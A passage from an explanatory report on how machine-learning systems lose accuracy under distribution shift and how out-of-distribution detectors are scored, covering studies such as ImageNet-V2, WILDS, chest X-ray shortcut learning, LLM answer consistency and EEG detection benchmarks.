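| Always more than a distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and ordinary inputs fill a convex region (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
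| The same, with ordinary inputs spread over the region without spikes | Yes | No |

The method for the second row accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example and flags it otherwise. It flags every foreign input, because all of them are farther than $\tau$ from every ordinary input. False alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the region. The number of examples this takes can grow exponentially with the number of measurements in each input, and someone has to supply both $\tau$ and a distance measure for which the condition holds. The condition clearly fails for pixel-by-pixel distance between handwritten characters, since a letter O can be very close to a zero. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and standard benchmarks have favourable properties like these, but how well they do has to be measured by experiment.

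Gradual change adds a further difficulty, because a detector's threshold has to move as ordinary inputs change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares two cases to derive a limit on what any method can guarantee if it adjusts the threshold without labels. Suppose 20% of recent images look strange. They might be letters, or they might be digits from a new group of writers. If they are digits, a detector with a permitted false alarm rate of 5% may flag only 5% of all recent images. Without labels it can't distinguish the two cases, so the same limit applies when the images are letters. A detector that could distinguish them could flag all the letters and 5% of the digits, or 24% of all the images. The method without labels can therefore guarantee to flag at most 5/24 (about 21%) as many images as that detector. Labels for a small random sample of the strange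 images would show which case the office faces.

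## Experiments on accuracy when the data change

Researchers can't tell from theory how much accuracy a system will lose in a new setting, so they measure it. They train networks on labelled data from one setting, then compare the networks' accuracy on held-out examples from that setting (familiar data) with their accuracy on labelled examples from another (shifted data).

### Rebuilding a famous benchmark

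ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark in image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*) repeated the procedure that had produced its test images to see whether models would score as well on new photographs. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. The resulting 10,000 images are called ImageNet-V2. They also made 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs.

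Every network did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

Chance can't explain falls of this size, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Over-tuning to the old test images also seems unlikely to be the cause. Researchers had spent almost a decade adjusting their networks to those images, but the later networks, which had the most opportunity for over-tuning, lost less accuracy than the early ones. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.69 points on the new one.

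Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the networks almost matched their original ImageNet accuracies. Small differences in how people filter photographs can therefore change a score by more than ten points. But nobody retrained the networks on data collected in the new way, as NIST had done with the students' digits, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell because the images were harder or because they were unfamiliar.

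### Hospitals, wheat fields and software projects

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, made the same kind of comparison for shifts that arise in practice. They assembled ten datasets with the help of specialists in each field. Where they had enough data, they tested two networks on the same shifted examples, one trained only on the old setting and one trained on a mixture of old and new. The difference between the two then reflects the shift and not the difficulty of the new examples. These are the results for the seven datasets scored by accuracy:

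| Task | What changes | Accuracy without the shift | Accuracy with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying the altered gene from images of cells | Experimental batch | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites, worst region | Year | 48.6% | 32.3% |
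| Completing computer code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Spotting toxic comments | Average compared with worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | Average compared with 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9% | 53.8% |

The comparison is cleanest for the cells, the wheat and the satellite images, where both figures come from the shifted data. For the tumour slides, the 93.2% comes from the training hospitals, so some of the gap may arise because the new hospital's slides are harder. The last row overstates the effect because chance would put some reviewers well below the average even if all of them were equally easy to predict.

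Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in accuracy, so the table shows how much ordinary changes can reduce accuracy, but not how often they reduce it that much. They tried and rejected several other datasets, including ones for object recognition while driving in different places and for review ratings across product categories and years, because accuracy barely fell.

They also tried three training methods designed to withstand shift, which clearly beat ordinary training only on toxic comments. The best method there raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56% to 70%, still 22 points below the average accuracy without the shift.

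### Accuracy on the line

The networks tested on ImageNet-V2 lost accuracy, but their ranking barely changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this holds more widely, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The distance from 98% to 99% is about eleven times the distance from 50% to 51%.

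The points often fell very close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Longer training or more data of the same kind only moved a model along the line.

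This linear relationship is much more regular than the theory requires. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues only limits how far the two accuracies can differ, and any pattern is possible within that limit. The line means that the system with the best score on familiar data is probably also a buyer's best choice for the new setting. But the line's position varies from shift to shift, so someone still has to label shifted data to learn whether that system is accurate enough.

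Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The worst was the set of tumour slides, where models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

### Equal in testing, different in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer an explanation for this kind of spread. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different systems that score equally well on held-out data. Since the procedure selects only by score, small arbitrary choices determine which system it produces, such as the random seed, the number that sets the network's initial parameters and the order of its examples.

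They distinguish underspecification from cases where a bad rule improves accuracy on the training data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so any network that made full use of the data would have learned to rely on it, and retraining with another seed wouldn't have helped. With underspecification, two networks trained identically apart from the seed can have different faults, and one may have no fault that matters.

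D'Amour and colleagues found signs of underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They recommend stress tests in addition to the usual held-out score. For a digit reader, a tester could compare accuracy between groups of writers, run the system on scans from another machine, or add a crossbar to a seven and check that the answer stays the same. Testers need to use the exact network that will go into service, because a new version trained the same way on the same data may behave differently even if its held-out score is the same.

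### How a network learns the wrong cue

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other settings. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how a neural network comes to depend on one. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

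A network trained to identify where an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The network could still have identified the source without the token, because in a sample of NIH images nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to do so.

To see how this affects diagnosis, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Each set had a 5% rate of pneumonia overall, but they varied how the cases were split between the two sources. They then tested the networks on new X-rays from both sources and on X-rays from Indiana.

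| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the first row, a Mount Sinai X-ray is 99 times as likely to show pneumonia as an NIH one. The network can therefore eliminate many of its training errors by giving a higher score to every image with Mount Sinai's markings, and the training program is given no information that a metal token isn't a symptom. A system that ignored the lungs and used only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on test data with the same mix, but those markings don't help identify who is ill in Indiana.

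The ordinary held-out test makes matters worse because its images contain the same correlation, so the network scores higher by using it. The gains in the middle column are much larger than chance would explain. The losses at Indiana are less certain, since only 39 of its images showed pneumonia and each AUROC there has a margin of error of about 0.09.

The real, unadjusted data had the same defect. A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on a mixed test set but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The lower figures are the relevant ones because a doctor at either place already knows which hospital it is. The mixed test score therefore far overstated how well the network would perform at any one hospital. Pooling the data did not visibly harm performance in Indiana, where this network scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for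 networks trained on a single source.

A network can rely on such cues even when the genuine evidence is sufficient. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, tested this by training a classifier to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, in a form where the digit alone always sufficed. They added a signal, like a background colour, that agreed with the right answer more often than not. The more often it agreed in training, the worse the classifier did when the researchers reversed the signal.

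A simplified example shows one reason. Suppose a classifier takes a weighted sum of two signals, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The digit signal is always right, and the background signal is right 90% of the time. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and changes each in proportion to how well its signal matches the answers, so after the first step the background has 0.8 times the digit's weight. The background's weight later settles near $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 1.1, where the effect of the many agreeing examples balances that of the few exceptions. The digit's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because examples that the classifier already gets right have less and less effect. Raising it from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as much training. In practice, developers stop training long before the background becomes negligible.

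The X-ray results so far show that networks can exploit a hospital's markings, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed directly that they do in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive and negative X-rays from different collections, as many developers had done early in the pandemic. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions shifted with the markers, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

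DeGrave and colleagues add that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. For example, patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a network could use it to score well on either. Better data collection removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals.

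### When the better model does worse

If spurious correlations are common, a network that relies on them more should do better on familiar data and worse on other data. Accuracy on the line seemed to show that this rarely happens. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies looked at too narrow a selection of models.

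They returned to the tumour slides with ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each network a hundred times, using every combination of ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at the training hospitals did slightly worse at the new one. The trend became obvious when they added versions trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes, which is close to what previous researchers had done.

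They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, but they can't say how common the problem is. Developers usually keep the version with the best score on familiar data, and in these cases that means discarding the version that would work best in the new setting. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the usual correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data.

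In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that even in datasets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data also seem to have higher accuracy on shifted data, the relationship reverses on some of the shifted examples. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded whether each model classified each shifted example correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of these examples, of a given size, on which the models' accuracy correlates most negatively with their accuracy on familiar data. Because there are far too many subsets to try them all, OODSelect gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the correlation, with a penalty that keeps their total near the chosen size.

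They count a correlation of $-0.3$ or lower as a reversal. The largest subsets that met this standard were:

| Shifted data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
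| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the models had to say whether an image showed any abnormality. Over all the new hospital's images, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was about 0.85, a good example of accuracy on the line. On a subset of 40,000 images, 56% of the total, the correlation was $-0.97$. On a subset of 55,000 images, the negative correlation was much weaker, reported in the paper as both $-0.46$ and $-0.60$. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest.

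Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This describes the subset of 40,000 X-rays better than the largest one, where the relationship is weak. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy could be lost. On the tumour slides, every model still did better than chance on the selected images.

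One objection is that subsets chosen for failure are bound to show failure. If there were only two models, this objection would be enough to dismiss the result. Suppose one model is right on 90% of images and another on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. On 18% of the images, only the better model is right. If those images are removed, the worse model has 98% accuracy on the remaining 82% and the better one has 88%. The order of the models is then reversed on most of the data, even though neither relies on a spurious correlation.

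Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by choosing the subset with some models and measuring the correlation on others. If unrelated errors caused the reversal, it would vanish in the second group, but it persisted even when the two groups had entirely different designs. Random subsets kept the normal positive correlation. The correlation was usually near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the effect, although the correlation reached $-0.44$ for some sizes of the chest X-ray subset.

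These checks show that the better models share errors on those particular images. They do not show whether anyone could identify in advance the new patients on whom the models will fail, because the researchers held out models but not images. The cause is also uncertain. The X-ray collections followed different labelling guidelines, and a model that has learned one hospital's guidelines very well will disagree more often with another's. Such a concept shift would produce the same reversal without any misleading mark on the image.

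Selecting images that look unfamiliar does not reliably find these subsets either. When the researchers selected the images least similar to the training data, as measured by a separate network, the correlation usually stayed positive.

### Training without the strongest storms

In most of these experiments, the old and new data differ in many ways at once. Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test, because researchers can delete one kind of event from the historical record and leave the rest unchanged. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. They then tested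 both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Although its training data included plenty of weaker storms, it did not extrapolate from them. Strong cyclones are so rare that this failure hardly affected the average score, which a buyer would normally look at.

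Other versions of the network were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. They had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, so the network had carried over part of what it learned from strong storms elsewhere. It handled strong storms in a new place better than storms stronger than any it had trained on. For a storm stronger than any on record, no other basin has examples to learn from. The experiment tested only one network.

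### Whether broad pretraining removes the problem

Many developers now start from a network already trained on a large and varied dataset, or give written instructions to a general model. This could help because fewer inputs will be new to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

In the older experiments, pretraining had mixed effects on accuracy when the data changed. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data. For CIFAR-10 and satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch, so pretraining improved accuracy on shifted data only as much as its improvement on familiar data would predict. For wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line. On the tumour slides, pretraining did not make results at the new hospital any more predictable. Teney and colleagues doubt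 that more data alone will help, because a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias.

Salaudeen and colleagues ran general models that handle both images and text on their reversed subsets, without training them for the task. The reversals disappeared, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers don't call this robustness, because they don't know whether the models had seen the data before. The models may never have been trained on data from either hospital, making both sets equally new to them, or they may have been trained on all of it, since the datasets are public. Researchers can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a general model without knowing its training data.

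Unlike a frozen digit reader, a general language model can answer the same input differently each time, because it normally picks its words partly at random. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is how little the results change when the same prompt is run again, from perturbation stability, which is how little they change when someone alters an irrelevant detail of the prompt.

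In some tests, models score about the same each time they answer the same questions. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on a fixed set of project management questions, running each combination of model and prompt five times. Total scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points between runs, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. These models are no longer the strongest available, so current ones may well be steadier.

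A model's overall accuracy can stay the same while its results on individual cases change, so a stable average doesn't help an applicant whose form depends on one answer. For example, a model that scores 80% twice may have gone from right to wrong on 10% of the cases and from wrong to right on another 10%, which changes the result in one case in five. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found this pattern in 13 models tested on factual and mathematical questions and on rewordings with the same meaning. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5%, but models often answered a question correctly and then got the reworded version wrong, or the reverse. This happened even with the random choice of words switched off.

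*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models agree with their own answers when asked to judge them, and reran 200 of the cases five times each. On average, 92.3% of the runs matched the most common result for the case. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 96.0% and Mistral Large 82.5%, though each of these figures is based on about 15 cases. The scores make the models look more consistent than they are, because with two possible results and five runs the score cannot fall below 60%. They also measure agreement, not accuracy, so a model that made the same mistake every time would score 100%.

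Longer tasks leave more room for variation. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mehta that the success rate of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on eight runs in a row. The rate would drop to 1.7% if every task had a 60% chance of success on each run, and would stay at 60% if the agent always succeeded or always failed at any given task. The actual 25% lies in between, so such an agent does some tasks dependably and others only by luck, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish them.

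*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found instability in data analysis tasks that single runs had missed, and recommends repeating each prompt about 100 times. By the rule of three, even 100 repeats without a failure show only that the failure rate on that prompt is below about 3%. They don't show the failure rate on other prompts, because repeating one case does not sample the range of cases an office will receive.

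A company that offers a general model online can also change it while customers are using it. *GardenBench* checks for this by sending the same prompts to the same models at the same time every day. An office could do the same with a few hundred of its own cases whose correct answers it already has.

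## Experiments on detecting single unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the system flags inputs whose score passes a threshold. Fang and colleagues proved that no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input, so researchers measure how well detectors work on particular kinds. They run a trained network on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones the detector catches and how many familiar ones it flags by mistake.

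### How detectors score an input

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, aeroplanes and trucks. It turns each photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, called features, and its last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k}}.$$

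The simplest detector uses the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, and flags the photograph when this probability is low. Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 2 for aeroplane and 1 for truck. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability of a cat is 148.4/158.5, or 0.94, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the photograph. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this score in 2016, and it is still the usual baseline. Its weakness is that the three probabilities must add up to 1 even if the photograph shows a bicycle.

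Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 0, −3 and −4 give the same 0.94 as before, although low logits for every class might be a sign that the photograph shows none of them. The energy score keeps that information:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c} e^{f_c/T}.$$

Higher energy indicates a less familiar input. With the temperature $T$ set to 1, the energy is −5.07 for the first set of logits and −0.07 for the second.

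The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the logits. Engineers compute the average feature list $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score for an input with features $z$ is its squared distance from the nearest class average, in units of that variation:

$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

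For example, suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that is 3 away from the average on the first and 10 away on the second has a score of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, so the deviation of 3 counts nine times as much as the deviation of 10.

Outlier exposure changes the network and can keep the softmax score. The developers collect a set of foreign images and train on both sets at once, minimising

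$$\text{ordinary loss on familiar images} \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \Big(-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c(x')\Big) \text{ over foreign images } x'.$$

The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability, so training pushes the network towards giving each of the three classes a probability of one third for foreign images. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts relative to classifying the familiar images correctly. Energy-based fine-tuning similarly adds a penalty whenever a familiar image has an energy score above one limit or a foreign image has a score below another.

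Density models don't need class labels. Developers train a generative model to estimate $p(x)$, the probability density of the training inputs, and flag any input where the estimate is low.

### What the benchmark figures mean

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes the test sets of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the foreign images include CIFAR-10 photographs, which belong to different categories, and MNIST digits. The benchmark classes CIFAR-10 as "near", because its images resemble the familiar ones, and MNIST as "far". When AUROC is used to score detectors, the foreign images are the positive cases. *AOE* (2026) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, softmax has an AUROC of 0.88 on near images and 0.91 on far ones.

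The other common figure is the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, which researchers define in two incompatible ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) defines it as the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. A buyer has to find out which definition was used, because an FPR95 of 48% could mean that the detector misses almost half of the foreign inputs, or that it catches nearly all of them but also flags almost half of the familiar ones.

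The test sets can also be wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that in some widely used test sets of foreign images, more than half of the images show objects from ImageNet's own classes, so a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them. Balachandran found a different mistake in a test built from scanned documents, which treated memos as foreign although both the network and the detector had trained on memos. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 when he retrained without memos.

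### When most alarms are false

As with the digit reader's reported zeros, the share of alarms that are real depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which does not affect AUROC or FPR95. Suppose an office processes 100,000 forms, of which 1 in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of unfamiliar forms and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar forms and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are real.

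A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar forms with a 5% false alarm rate would be excellent by the standards of the benchmarks. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar forms both follow bell curves of the same width, its AUROC would be 0.99. But for half of its alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% while still catching 95%.

A detector can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false. At five cents per form, having clerks check all 5,090 flagged forms costs about $255, or $2.68 for each unfamiliar form caught. That is worth paying if a mistake costs a thousand dollars, but not if it costs one. However, the clerks would find nothing unusual in 98% of the forms they checked, so they might stop looking carefully. With the same detector, 68% of alarms would be real if unfamiliar inputs made up 10% of the forms instead of 0.1%.

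### The argument that classifiers are the wrong tool

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better scoring formula will not fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Softmax and energy scores measure how strongly the network favours the classes it was trained on, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are. None of these is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and training does not push them to match it.

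In their clearest example, they trained a network on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 95% of new images from these three classes. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network never had to tell cats from dogs during training, and the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', so a new formula applied to the same features couldn't separate them well.

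Spurious correlations make this worse, because the features then describe the wrong thing. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds and tested them on landscapes with no birds. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the energy score accepted 60% of the empty landscapes when the training backgrounds gave no clue to the type of bird, and 74% when the background matched the bird 90% of the time. The size of the increase is uncertain, because results varied by about 12 points between runs and each setting had only four runs. The networks classified 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

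Li and colleagues also measured how much of the problem comes from information missing from a network's features and how much from detectors using those features poorly. For each pairing of four ImageNet-trained networks with three foreign datasets, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples of both familiar and foreign features, which is an advantage no real detector has. When tested on held-out examples, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder foreign images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That term is slightly too strong, since a detector with a curved boundary could in principle do better, but the oracle's performance is a reasonable estimate of what the features allow.

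They then restricted the Mahalanobis method to the directions in feature space that worked best for each foreign dataset. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, because the other directions had been adding noise. But choosing these directions required foreign examples, and the choice did not carry over to other datasets. For one network, the 32 directions that most helped with ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside ImageNet's classes, made detection worse on textures and wildlife photographs.

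Lee and Kang fitted linear detectors on familiar and foreign features, much like the oracle. On new images from a foreign dataset used in the fitting, the average AUROC was 0.989 for ImageNet networks and 0.945 for CIFAR-100 networks. When they held out the whole foreign dataset, the averages fell to 0.917 and 0.747. The fitted detectors then did worse on CIFAR-100 than a simple distance score that used no foreign data, which scored 0.808. Much of the gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors therefore comes from knowledge of one particular foreign dataset, which a deployer won't have.

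Another problem with the softmax and energy scores is that the class is often uncertain even for familiar data. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the network rightly assigns probability to more than one label. Scores based on the logits separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also classified unfamiliar pictures of striped textures with as much confidence as familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, thresholds on these scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average.

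Li and colleagues tried the usual remedies as well:

- Outlier exposure improved detection of most new kinds of object. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed familiar objects in an altered form, which a deployer would usually want the network to classify.
- An extra class for foreign images worked only when the foreign images in training resembled those in use. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
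- Some methods measure how much a group of networks disagree, or how uncertain a network's parameters are. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, while dogs stay just as foreign. In their test, more data made detection worse.

### The case against density models

Li and colleagues argue that whether an input is more likely to be foreign depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{foreign})/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the input's probability under the training distribution. A generative model of the familiar data seems better suited to detecting foreign inputs because it estimates $p(x)$, but it does not estimate the numerator.

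They use single numbers to show that a better model of the familiar data can make a worse detector. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so a detector that uses it gives them the same score, although the foreign source almost never produces −2. Its AUROC is 0.86. A terrible model, centred far to the left of all the data, has a density that falls steadily from left to right across the data. A detector that uses this model therefore ranks larger numbers as more foreign, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible for these inputs.

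They found the same thing with real features. As they deliberately degraded a density model of ImageNet features, it became steadily better at detecting foreign images. Density also depends on how engineers encode the input. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale changes which images have the highest density but leaves the ratio the same.

This is a strong argument against expecting one density score to work on everything. It doesn't show that generative models are useless. In the example, the perfect model still did far better than guessing, and the deployer could not have known that the foreign inputs were on the right.

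### Brain recordings

A benchmark from August 2026 supports the argument against classifiers and complicates the one against generative models. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) used electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They trained a classifier to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones, and a generative model on the same recordings without labels. They then altered the test recordings in ways that can happen in a clinic, such as swapping two channels or using the wrong sampling rate, and checked whether each detector could tell the altered recordings from the originals. These are some of the AUROCs:

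| Change to the recording | Softmax | Energy | Likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.143 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.754 |
| Bipolar reference scheme | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.940 | 0.996 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz filtered out | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.475 | 0.604 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.990 |

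The classifier-based scores mostly performed about as well as guessing. Likelihood, the plain density score, sometimes did far worse. An AUROC of 0.016 means the generative model almost always gave the filtered recording a higher density than an original one. Li and colleagues warned about this kind of failure.

The reason is the number of measurements, 3,800 in each two-second recording. If these were independent draws from a standard bell curve, the most probable recording would be completely flat, with every value zero. But real draws would practically never be flat, because their squares would almost always add up to about 3,800. Removing the fast fluctuations can bring a recording closer to the flat one and so raise its density, while making it less like the training data. A score called typicality corrects for this by flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.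 Its AUROC on the same filtered recordings was 0.975.

SITN (Signal in the Noise) did best, and results on a second EEG dataset were similar. The generative model can turn random noise into a recording through a series of small steps. SITN runs those steps backwards and checks whether the result passes statistical tests for random noise, rather than ranking recordings by density. A familiar recording should pass, while a foreign one often fails. Bomatter and Gouk developed SITN themselves with a colleague, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

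SITN therefore shows that generative models can detect foreign data well. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, which concerns density used as a score. However, SITN did only slightly better than guessing when the researchers filtered out the lowest frequencies.

### Photographs and training recipes

The EEG results conflict with years of work on photographs, where classifier scores do much better than guessing. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. It tested 21 detectors, all of which use an ordinary classifier, on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a common image network. The versions shared the same design and ImageNet training data but were trained with different methods. Good detectors had average AUROCs of around 0.9.

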